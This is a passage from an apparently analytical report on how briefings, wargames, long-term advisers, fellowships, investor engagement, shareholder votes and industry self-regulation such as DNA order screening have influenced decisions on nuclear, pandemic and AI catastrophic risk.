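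But Reagan's public language had begun to soften before the game. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That was fourteen months before Proud Prophet and only weeks before he signed the directive, though people often quote the line as evidence of his later change of heart. His administration was already combining reassuring speeches with plans for a long nuclear war, so the tone of its speeches after June 1983 is weak evidence of the game's effect. A memo from Weinberger in the summer of 1983, or revised guidance that cited the game, would be much better evidence than the speeches or Bracken's account, which he published 29 years after the game.

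About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". That entry, written at the time, shows that the film affected him, but no one can show that Proud Prophet did.

The same diary entry is weaker evidence that the film changed his policy. In it, Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He had already believed both, and the film gave him no reason to choose between them. Within days of the broadcast, the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in West Germany, as it had long planned.

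Reagan had other reasons to worry that autumn. In November, Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on the real plan for nuclear war. In his diary, he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". Soviet leaders meanwhile appeared to fear an American attack, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer may have made that fear worse. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents in which Reagan considers the intelligence on this war scare and wonders whether the Soviets are "scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet them face to face to find out.

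Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled discussing reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, with Reagan throughout 1983 and part of 1984. His account comes from a 1988 memorandum released by the National Security Archive, so it is a recollection like Bracken's, though a much earlier one. The intelligence explains Reagan's wish for a meeting better than the film or the wargame does, because it informed him that the Soviet leadership was afraid, whereas the film could only make nuclear war more horrifying to him.

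Reagan made a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. In 1987, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to abolish a class of missiles. The film and the game may have strengthened Reagan's existing horror of nuclear war, but the evidence does not show that either changed a decision.

### Owners, money and timing

Organisers most often seek senior participants, but these cases give only modest evidence that seniority helps. Senior participants can take a finding to top decision-makers, as happened with Cygnus, but they also change jobs. Jeremy Hunt, one of the two ministers who promised further progress on Cygnus in April 2018, had left the health department by the end of July. By contrast, the people who tested Ebola care in 2015 came from hospitals and health agencies and worked in the service that later opened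 the new beds.

Making a named person or body responsible for the actions seems more important, provided that they have money and somebody checks their work. Nobody was made responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice. Two departments jointly chaired a board to oversee those from Cygnus, but it had too few staff and faced no consequences if it missed its deadline. Hallett's proposal for a published plan is sensible because it would let Parliament and local authorities see which department was late, but no government has yet followed her timetable for long enough to show that it works.

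The most consistent feature of the cases that led to action is a real threat at about the same time. The first anthrax letters came about three months after Dark Winter, and the Ebola epidemic was under way during the 2015 exercise. Both governments might have done much the same without any exercise. Covid-19 also came soon after Crimson Contagion, but it left too little time to prepare. An exercise may work best just before a small but frightening crisis, though organisers can't plan that timing.

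These cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because there are only a handful of them and several conditions usually occurred together. They are also famous because of what happened next. If an exercise had led a ministry to fix a minor fault and nothing had then gone wrong, there would have been no inquiry or books about it.

Reviews of the research literature cover many more exercises, but they mostly report effects on participants rather than on government decisions. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence. There is much less evidence on whether those gains last or whether organisations change. Hallett's evidence on staff turnover is a reason to doubt that the gains last, because a department loses what an official learned when that official leaves.

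An organiser of exercises on AI or engineered pathogens could test whether follow-up helps. After an exercise with 22 lessons, the organiser would identify an official responsible for each lesson, randomly choose half of the lessons, and ask the officials responsible for those to report progress every month. A year later, someone who did not know which lessons had been followed up would judge how many of each half were complete. If 36 percent would be completed without follow-up, as with Cygnus, the formula used earlier for ControlAI's briefings suggests that one exercise could detect only a very large increase, to about 86 percent. Five exercises of that size would provide 55 lessons in each half, enough to detect an increase to about 62 percent. The number of exercises needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because lessons from the same exercise often depend on the same department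 and budget.

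## Advising governments from within and over years

An adviser can work with the same officials for years, whereas a briefing or an exercise is over in hours. Some advisers submit evidence to inquiries or help a department compile its risk register, the list of hazards a government plans for. Others help to draft bills or run all-party parliamentary groups, informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest. Some join a ministry or a legislator's staff through a fellowship or a secondment, a temporary posting from another employer. They all hope officials will come to trust them and ask for their help when there is a chance to act.

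Most of the evidence that governments act on long-term advice about catastrophic risk comes from testimony and case histories. Advisers can cite an American law on global catastrophic risk and ideas that passed from scientists to Soviet leaders, but no randomised trial has tested whether such advice works. The closest trial, of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, concerned children and families and followed bills for only six months.

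### Hundreds of policy ideas for the British government

Around 2014, the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that looks for the most effective ways to do good, spent a year suggesting policies to the British government. Its team of seven, including the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, came up with hundreds of options, covering poverty and animal suffering as well as extinction. The team had more than a dozen meetings with politicians, advisers and civil servants, which were easier to get than it had expected.

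The policymakers set aside the vast majority of the ideas without investigating them. Many would have cost the government money. Shelters against a global catastrophe were "too weird", more immigration was too unpopular, and special interests could have blocked larger crates for pigs. The team concluded that an idea had the best chance if politicians had to give up almost nothing to adopt it.

Two proposals on dangerous technology were examined more closely. One was an international panel on biotechnology risks, modelled on the United Nations panel that summarises climate science. Steve Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, already had funding to set up such a body. He consulted more than fifty experts, found no senior figure willing to champion it, and returned the rest of the money. Climate scientists had attracted funding to their field by warning of the danger, but biologists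 who did the same would have risked restrictions on their own work.

The other proposal was a parliamentary committee inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. Such committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them, and the witnesses would have had little research on solutions to present. The team judged both ideas premature and decided to build agreement about the problem first.

This advice was sensible at the time but was soon out of date. Within about four years a House of Lords committee was taking evidence on AI, and a Commons committee opened its inquiry into AI safety in 2026. It is unclear whether the Centre's work helped bring about either. The Centre did succeed in getting attention within government. Its report on technological risks circulated in several departments, and the government's chief scientist invited the Centre to write a chapter on existential risk for an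 annual report.

The Centre's candid account gives a rough base rate, which is useful because few organisations publish the ideas that officials turned down. One year of work on hundreds of ideas led to two serious investigations into technological risk, and the team reported no adopted policy.

### What advisers recommend

*Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from six cases of CSER's policy work, all of which the original CSER guide of 2021 describes as successful. Readers can see what these efforts had in common, but can't tell whether failed efforts had it too.

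Cambridge students studied how different countries represent future generations in politics and published a paper recommending a parliamentary group on the subject. They then worked with CSER to recruit enough MPs and peers to form one. The group later prepared a briefing for a bill on the welfare of future generations, and CSER researchers helped to draft it. Lord Bird introduced the bill, which passed the Lords but ran out of time in the Commons and did not become law.

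CSER helped the World Health Organization design a system for spotting emerging threats and coached its staff through the first use. This was a smaller aim than a new law, but the organisation could use the system straight away.

Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers to ask officials what they need before designing a study, and to suggest which budget could be cut if they propose increasing another. The 2021 guide recommends contacting political advisers for short-term aims and civil servants for long-term ones. It also suggests showing politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes. Both versions favour a few devoted members of Parliament over many mild supporters. ControlAI has publicly sought as many signatories as it could, but it also relied on one committed MP, Alex Sobel, to introduce its bill.

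These recommendations are plausible, but they come almost entirely from the people giving the advice. The 2021 guide drew on a survey of nine CSER experts, interviews with six, a focus group of 26, and interviews with one policymaker and one intermediary between science and government. British universities also have a reason to report influence, because the national research assessment rewards it. The guide does acknowledge that officials sometimes don't use the advice and that credit is hard to trace.

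People who work on food supply after a global catastrophe are blunter about the limits of research. They worry about a sudden cooling, for example after a nuclear war, that would ruin harvests across the world. In interviews, nine experts on catastrophic risk policy typically said their colleagues overrate research and underrate advocacy. They thought research improves a proposal but does little to get it adopted. They recommended presenting the issue as one of climate or national security, and waiting for the right moment. Short grants make that difficult because advocates need years to build relationships.

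The experts also distinguished between levels of government commitment. Getting a government to keep a plan on file can be fairly easy, but nobody may use it when the disaster comes. Listing a risk on the risk register is probably necessary for most government funding but achieves little by itself. British experience supports this, since pandemic influenza had been prominent on the national register for years when Exercise Cygnus showed that the country was unready.

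Six of seven experts who answered a survey thought ten full-time advocates would have at least a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough in their country, and three put it above 50 percent. The respondents had links to effective altruism, and people who favour advocacy may overestimate what it can do. Their pessimism about research may not apply everywhere, since a session on the evidence apparently led some Brazilian mayors to send tax reminders. But a national plan for feeding people without normal harvests is a much bigger request.

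### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The 2022 US law that defined existential risk is the clearest success of this route, at least in getting a decision made. Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, held the two senior posts on the Senate homeland security committee and introduced the bill that June. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists one more senator from each party as a sponsor. Representative Michael McCaul introduced a version in the House.

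ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that this little-known outside group lobbied on both versions of the bill. Three of its four lobbyists had worked for Congress or a federal agency. One had run a preparedness office at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and had worked for the Senate committee that handled the bill.

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2022) complained that the government had never assessed these risks together. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* argued that preparation was cheap, comparing the $65 billion the White House wanted to prevent the next pandemic with the more than $16 trillion Covid-19 had cost.

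Portman explained the bill by saying that Covid-19 had revealed "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*). The pandemic probably made the bill possible, and advocates may have helped by having arguments and contacts ready. Without the senators' papers or testimony, nobody can say what persuaded them or how much the advocates added.

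Congress put a revised text of the bill into the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December 2022. The standalone bill had reached the Senate's calendar ten days earlier but went no further. The British bill on future generations had no larger bill to carry it, and this may explain more of the difference in outcome than the quality of the advocacy does.

The revision also weakened the bill. The committee's version would have created an interagency committee to assess the risks. The final law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives the work to the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, who must coordinate with officials from sixteen other departments and offices. They have to deliver:

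- an assessment of the likelihood and consequences of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with a forecast of whether the risk will change in the next ten;
- a strategy, added to each federal emergency plan, for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, even if critical infrastructure fails for a long time.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on these risks in Spanish-speaking countries, notes that the law also requires a national exercise to test the strategy.

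RAND produced the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024) and announced it that October in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, according to New Space Economy's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Overall, RAND concluded that the risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the coming decade.

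Congress now has an official statement of the danger, but the law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. That interval is much too long for AI, though it may be short enough for volcanoes.

PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* includes a copy of the law dated September 2026, which still contains the duty to write the strategy. By early December there was no public sign that the government had finished the strategy or held the exercise. Agencies do not publish every emergency plan, so it may have done some of the work privately.

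FEMA was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, according to *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026). *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency's administrator issued a memorandum in late September that essentially redefined "emergency management". Neither report concerns the 2022 law, but an agency whose purpose is still unsettled is unlikely to make supervolcanoes a priority. The law also lost its main sponsor when Portman retired from the Senate less than two weeks after it took effect.

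Advocates still have work to do after the law's passage, because some of the duties it set are unfinished. They can ask any member of the committees that oversee FEMA to find out what has happened to the strategy.

### Pugwash and the back channel to Moscow

Nuclear arms control offers a longer record, and historians have checked some of it in Soviet archives. Twenty-two scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences became regular. Participants attended as private individuals and spoke confidentially, but many advised their governments and could pass ideas on to them.

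Scientists quickly influenced the Soviet position in negotiations over a nuclear test ban, but not the resulting treaty. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could reveal secret underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground testing legal, so it did not need the detectors.

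Talks between American and Soviet scientists may have contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists had argued since the early 1960s that such defences would lead each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet documents and interviews to argue that years of talks at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller joint study group had helped change Soviet minds.

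Evangelista's case is stronger than one that relies only on participants' memories, but self-interest could also explain why Moscow wanted limits on missile defence. By 1972 the United States was building its own system. Evangelista found, too, that the scientists' influence depended on whether Soviet leaders were willing to listen, so the scientists could prepare arguments at the conferences but had to wait for a leader who wanted them.

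Pugwash had advantages that most advisers lack. Its members included people who had built the weapons, and two hostile governments had few other ways to talk informally. Pugwash is a better precedent for discussions between American and Chinese AI scientists than for a charity that wants a risk added to a government's risk register. It also shows that a proper evaluation can take decades, since much of the Soviet evidence became available only that long after the events.

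### How existential-risk advocates judge their own influence

Advocates today try to estimate their influence in advance. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), the legal scholar John Bliss interviewed 53 people over three years, most of them lawyers and other advocates working on existential risk. Bliss also observed meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a group that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020.

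These advocates choose their cause by looking for a problem that is important, neglected and possible to influence. They then work backwards from their goal to the steps that would achieve it. They first concentrated on engineered pandemics because they thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories could help, and moved to AI when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared there.

Before each project, the advocates ask what would happen without their involvement. For example, the group debated at length whether its comments on a United Nations declaration would make any difference, and how else its staff could use the time. This is a good habit that should prevent some wasted effort, but a forecast made before a project doesn't measure what the project achieved. Bliss writes that the advocates took a leading role in many recent efforts on AI and existential risk but, to protect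 confidentiality, describes only those they agreed to disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the forecasts. Bliss also became a participant in the group's strategy discussions, and acknowledges that this may have made the account more favourable.

Many interviewees were reluctant to "go broad", meaning to build a mass movement, because they feared that public campaigning would make the issue partisan and replace careful reasoning with slogans. The growing party divide over AI in American state politics is some evidence for the fear of partisanship.

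When advisers work quietly, fewer people can object. One interviewee thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they tend to neglect unlikely disasters and future generations. That may be a fair criticism of the public, but it is an uncomfortable principle for unelected advisers to act on. Bliss found the community disproportionately white, male and elite-educated, and recommends that it recruit more widely.

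### Fellowships and the charge of capture

This criticism is sharpest in Washington, where outside money pays for some government staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows it to pay their salaries while they work for the government. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others went to the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Many fellows get permanent jobs afterwards.

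A fellowship could be a very effective way to influence policy. Zelizer's trials suggest that legislators respond to information from a staffer, and a fellow is available every day. This potential influence is also why critics want to know who pays for the fellows. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Both funders are part of the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, major supporters of effective altruism.

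The Washington Examiner points out that some Horizon fellows worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists favour. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then, in August 2025, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying such chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their views and leaves their work to the host office. Some fellows have publicly criticised apocalyptic claims about AI.

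The reporting shows access and a shared funder, but not that the funder directed anyone's work. Many national security conservatives want export controls for reasons unrelated to extinction, and Banks might well have introduced his bill anyway. But a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. An office with few technical staff will learn about AI largely from the person it gets for free, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

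A related complaint is that the network crowds out other opinions. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the influence of effective altruists, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who says that constant repetition has led much of Washington to assume that AI poses an existential risk. The researcher believes people skipped investigating whether the risk exists. This is one anonymous opinion, but the researcher asked for anonymity for fear of losing funding. If others share that fear, officials will hear less disagreement than there is.

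An official who wants a second opinion may also get it from people connected to the first adviser. RAND wrote the assessment that Congress ordered, and it also hosts Horizon fellows. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND has advised the American government for decades and was an obvious choice for the assessment, so these links do not discredit its findings. But agreement among RAND, Horizon's fellows and groups with the same donors is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected advisers.

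The network's members do not agree on everything, though. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI, a stronger demand than most advisers make. It closed after its usual donors declined to keep funding it. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* argues that the field needs more advocates who can build relationships with policymakers. The closure is evidence that the network does not follow a single well-funded plan. It also shows how easily advocates who rely on years of trust can lose their contacts when a grant ends.

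Fellowships would be fairly easy to test. If more offices want a fellow than Horizon can supply, it could assign fellows by lottery and compare the bills introduced by offices that did and did not get one. The Washington Examiner counted fifteen offices that have hosted fellows. By the formula used for ControlAI's briefings, a trial with fifteen offices in each group could probably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20 to 65 percent in the share that introduce a bill on AI. To detect a smaller effect, Horizon would need to combine several years of placements.

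A trial would not settle the complaint about capture, because a larger effect would worry the critics more. Donors could respond by also funding sceptical researchers, or by giving the money to an independent body that chooses the fellows. Donors would then have less say over who advises the government, but officials would have more reason to trust the advice.

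## Executives, boards, investors and employees

The head of a company that makes a dangerous technology can often just stop selling it, which is faster than government restriction, since a minister usually needs officials, money and perhaps a new law. That speed attracts people who worry about existential risk, but executives also answer to shareholders and have to consider competitors who may not follow them. Researchers have tested a few ways of influencing companies, mostly on transport investment and climate change. For catastrophic risk, the only evidence is case histories, many of them about companies' promises.

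### When a safeguard pays

A company that considers only its own finances will adopt a safeguard if

p × L + r > c.

Here p is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster, and L is what the disaster would cost the company. The term r covers other gains, such as customers' trust or easier recruitment, and c is the cost of the safeguard, including any business lost to competitors.

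Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points and the company is worth $500 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so p × L is at most $500 million, even if the disaster would kill everyone. A $1 billion safeguard with no other benefit would therefore lose the company money. Executives have their own lives to lose and may care about other people's, so they do not decide by this formula alone. But the formula helps distinguish the kinds of pressure on them. A briefing can change an executive's estimate of p, and a liability law can raise L. Investors, customers and staff affect r, while an agreement among competitors can lower c.

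The duty to shareholders usually leaves American directors room to adopt a costly safeguard, because courts seldom overrule an honest business decision and directors can defend the safeguard as protection for the company's long-term value. Competition is the harder obstacle because, unlike a law, an executive's decision does not bind the company's domestic rivals. If a delay merely sends customers to a less careful rival, the company loses money and the world may be no safer.

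### Scenario planning with managers

In scenario planning, managers judge their real plans against several possible futures. Unlike in the crisis exercises that governments hold, nobody has to play a role. Shell made the method famous by responding well to the oil shock of 1973, and 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it by 1981. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran the best test with experienced people, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). They held one-day workshops for three American transport bodies, attended by company heads, transport executives and government planners. Participants said whether the host body should make particular investments, such as roads and rail lines, over the next thirty years. They answered before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and again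 after seeing them all.

After seeing all the scenarios, participants changed 55 percent of their judgments in one workshop and 70 percent in another. A judgment counted as changed if the participant made a different recommendation or held the same one with more or less confidence. Average confidence hardly changed. In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for committing to specific projects, the least flexible type of investment, fell from 65 to 50 percent.

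There was no comparison group, because the hosts wanted to use everyone's advice. Some people will change an answer just because they are asked twice, and the workshop with more changes also used a finer confidence scale, which records smaller fluctuations. The shift towards flexibility is harder to dismiss because it went mostly in one direction. But only 27 people made the 351 recommendations behind it, and they were not accountable for the results.

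The scenario that participants worked through first also affected their opinions. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in that scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent of the changes were against it. The researchers had assigned people to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so prior opinion is unlikely to explain this, though the same people supplied both the group's verdict and the later judgments. A campaigner who shows executives a single catastrophe may therefore get answers that reflect that scenario. The most confident people changed about 36 percent of their judgments after one scenario, compared with almost 70 percent among the rest.

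The more controlled evidence comes from students. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that participants rated this quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* found that players of a business simulation who imagined several futures were more likely to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

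These effects are useful for a company facing an uncertain danger. An AI developer that preferred flexible plans might release a model to a few customers first, or avoid contracts that make a delay very expensive. But none of these studies tracked what a company did afterwards. Executives who used the climate simulator En-ROADS sometimes reported setting an internal carbon price, which is at least a company decision. After the US Army's cyber exercise with technology executives, Breaking Defense reported follow-up by the Army, including a possible policy on AI agents' autonomy, but none by the firms.

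### Private requests from investors

An investor can use letters, calls and meetings to ask a company for a change without putting it to a vote. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of 2,152 such attempts by one large investor at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Eighteen percent succeeded. The successful attempts took an average of two or three contacts and almost a year and a half, though half of them succeeded within a year.

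The investor succeeded in 24 percent of its attempts to change how a company was governed but only 13 percent of those on environmental and social issues, which also took more contacts (3.7 per attempt compared with 2.2). Companies agreed more often if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. It also helped if the investor had succeeded with them before, or if other investors and interested groups joined in, particularly on environmental and social requests.

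Asset managers can use the study to argue that such requests don't hurt shareholders. In the year after a successful request, the company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by about 7 percent. After a failed request, the share price didn't react. But the requests may not have caused the gain, since companies that are about to do well may find it easier to agree. The success rate also doesn't measure influence, because some companies would have made the change anyway.

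Persistence seems to matter, although the evidence is only a correlation. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises an academic study in which requests made in a single letter, call or meeting succeeded about 1 percent of the time. That rate may be low because investors give up after one call when a company is plainly unwilling. Requests on subjects that affected the company's finances were also far more likely to succeed, as the formula would predict.

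Investors who act together may do better if one of them leads. In *Coordinated Engagements*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) studied 31 joint campaigns on environmental and social issues, organised through a United Nations-backed investor network. The average campaign involved 26 investors and lasted about two years, and 52.7 percent succeeded. The network gave 15 of the campaigns a lead investor, which the researchers estimate increased the success rate by 23–31 percent. Lead investors from the company's own country did especially well. The network did not assign leaders at random, so the campaigns with leaders may have differed in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for the companies' characteristics and each coalition's make-up.

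The requests, the companies and the standards for counting a success all differed between the joint campaigns and the lone investor of 1999–2009, so the 52.7 percent does not show that joint campaigns are three times as effective. A campaigner with a modest shareholding can still learn from the comparison to find a large local investor to lead before recruiting dozens of supporters.

### A letter, a rule and a coalition

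The one large randomised trial of investor pressure tested a letter from an index provider, a company that compiles lists of shares for funds to follow. Under the provider's rule for its climate indices, companies without an independently verified climate target would lose weight in the index each year and drop out by 2030. Heeb and Kölbel (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, randomly chose 300 of 1,227 companies without such a target. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each of the 300 to point out the rule, which was already public.

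By the end of January 2023, 21.0 percent of the companies that got the letter had set a target or committed to one, compared with 15.7 percent of those that didn't get it. The 5.3-point gain has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to ten points. The updated summary in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) reports a gain of 6.4 points within two years and a fall of about 18 percent in reported emissions after four.

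The 18 percent fall in average emissions is surprisingly large. The extra 6.4 percent of companies that set targets because of the letter could hardly have cut enough to cause it on their own. The letter may also have influenced companies that would have set a target anyway, or changed how companies report emissions. Or the estimate may be too high.

A letter costs very little, so sending one would be worthwhile even at the smaller figure for targets. But this letter reminded the chair of a consequence that was already coming, which the company could avoid by meeting a standard that an outside body checked. A letter about extinction from AI could usually cite neither such a consequence nor such a standard. Investors could create something similar by agreeing on an independent test of AI developers' safety plans and excluding companies that failed it from an index, though this would not work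 for companies whose shares are not publicly traded.

Size alone does not seem to give investors much influence. Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, grew from 225 members in 2017 to more than 700 in 2023, when its members held an average of 19.5 percent of the shares in the companies it targeted. Hastreiter (2025), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, compared those companies with other large emitters and found no significant effect on their climate disclosure or emissions per unit of output. The targeted companies set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but not short-term ones. A larger combined shareholding made no clear difference.

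The coalition had chosen its first hundred companies by their emissions and later added others at its own discretion. The effect on targets came mainly from the companies added later, which the coalition may have picked because they were already willing to act. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, so any conflict of interest would have favoured the coalition. Chief executives also risk little by setting long-term targets, because their successors will have to meet them.

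### Votes on AI

Investors who fail to persuade a company in private can put a proposal to all shareholders. Such votes are usually advisory, but strong support embarrasses the board. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on votes, reports falling support for proposals on AI at Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon and Meta in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Average support was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The subjects included data centres' emissions, deepfakes, discrimination and the sources of training data. None of the proposals Glass Lewis describes was about extinction.

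The vote results at Alphabet and Meta understate support for the proposals among other shareholders. The founders own less than 20 percent of each company by value, but their special shares give them 52.9 percent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 percent at Meta. If everyone voted and the founders opposed every proposal, support among the other shareholders would be about 2.12 times the overall figure at Alphabet and 2.55 times at Meta.

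| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Overall support | Estimated support without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on risks from AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on risks from AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Report on data centres and climate goals | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
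| Formal board oversight of AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The proposal closest to existential risk received the least support. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that works with investors, asked Alphabet to make its board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, including risks to users' human rights. Even excluding the founders' votes, only about one vote in twelve supported it. Glass Lewis suggests that investors did not want to tell the board how to organise itself and may have thought the audit committee had enough to do. So investors who opposed the proposal were not necessarily content with how Alphabet manages AI.

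Large backers do not add many votes either. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a coalition of more than 40 investors supported another proposal at Alphabet, on how it oversees the risks of government contracts, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). The coalition managed $1.15 trillion, but its Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05 percent of the company's $4.4 trillion value. Investors did not expect the proposal to pass.

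Results outside the three giants are mixed. Shopify's shareholders rejected a proposal on responsible AI that the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026). At Microsoft, a request for a report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights won more than 26 percent of the vote in 2025 (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, 2026). It probably helped that the request concerns harm the sponsors say has already happened. Microsoft's shareholders are due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

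This route is also narrowing. Companies used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC largely stopped answering. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, finds that companies as a whole did not then exclude a larger share of proposals, but Amazon excluded seven of thirteen, including one on responsible AI. A year earlier, SEC staff had agreed to only five of Amazon's twelve requests to exclude proposals. An investor group organised a protest against the directors responsible, who still won 90–94 percent of the vote.

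Shareholders have submitted fewer proposals too. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues count 334 votes in the year to June 2026, compared with 627 two years earlier (*Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*). The SEC is preparing to leave the rules to the states (Law360, *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). At other companies, investors may need to rely more on private requests or the courts. Westcott describes six lawsuits over excluded proposals in 2026. Three companies settled early, and a judge ordered a fourth to restore the proposal.

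### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA acted on a catastrophic risk before any law required it. Laboratories order DNA by sending these companies a sequence, and a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, a company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If an order matches, an expert reviews it and checks who the customer is.

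In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both orders and customers. The consortium estimated that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US government published voluntary guidance, in draft the month the consortium was founded and in final form in 2010.

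Several things made this easier than most safety measures. A handful of companies controlled the market, so an agreement among them removed most of the fear that a careful company would lose orders to a careless one. Screening was cheap compared with the price of DNA at the time. Regulation was plainly possible, and a company whose product turned up in a biological attack might not have survived. In the formula, c was low and L was high. Scientists and officials who had warned about the danger for years probably helped, but there is no way to tell how much, because the companies had commercial reasons to agree with them.

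The arrangement has become harder to maintain. DNA is now much cheaper but the expert time needed for screening is not, so screening takes a larger share of the price. Many newer suppliers do not belong to the consortium. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. That year the government tried to strengthen the incentive to screen by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do so. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

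Companies can still respond quickly to a specific fault. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team had privately told the software's developers, and several improved their products before the paper came out. A repair like this costs little and makes a product better, so it is weak evidence of whether the same companies would turn away a profitable customer.

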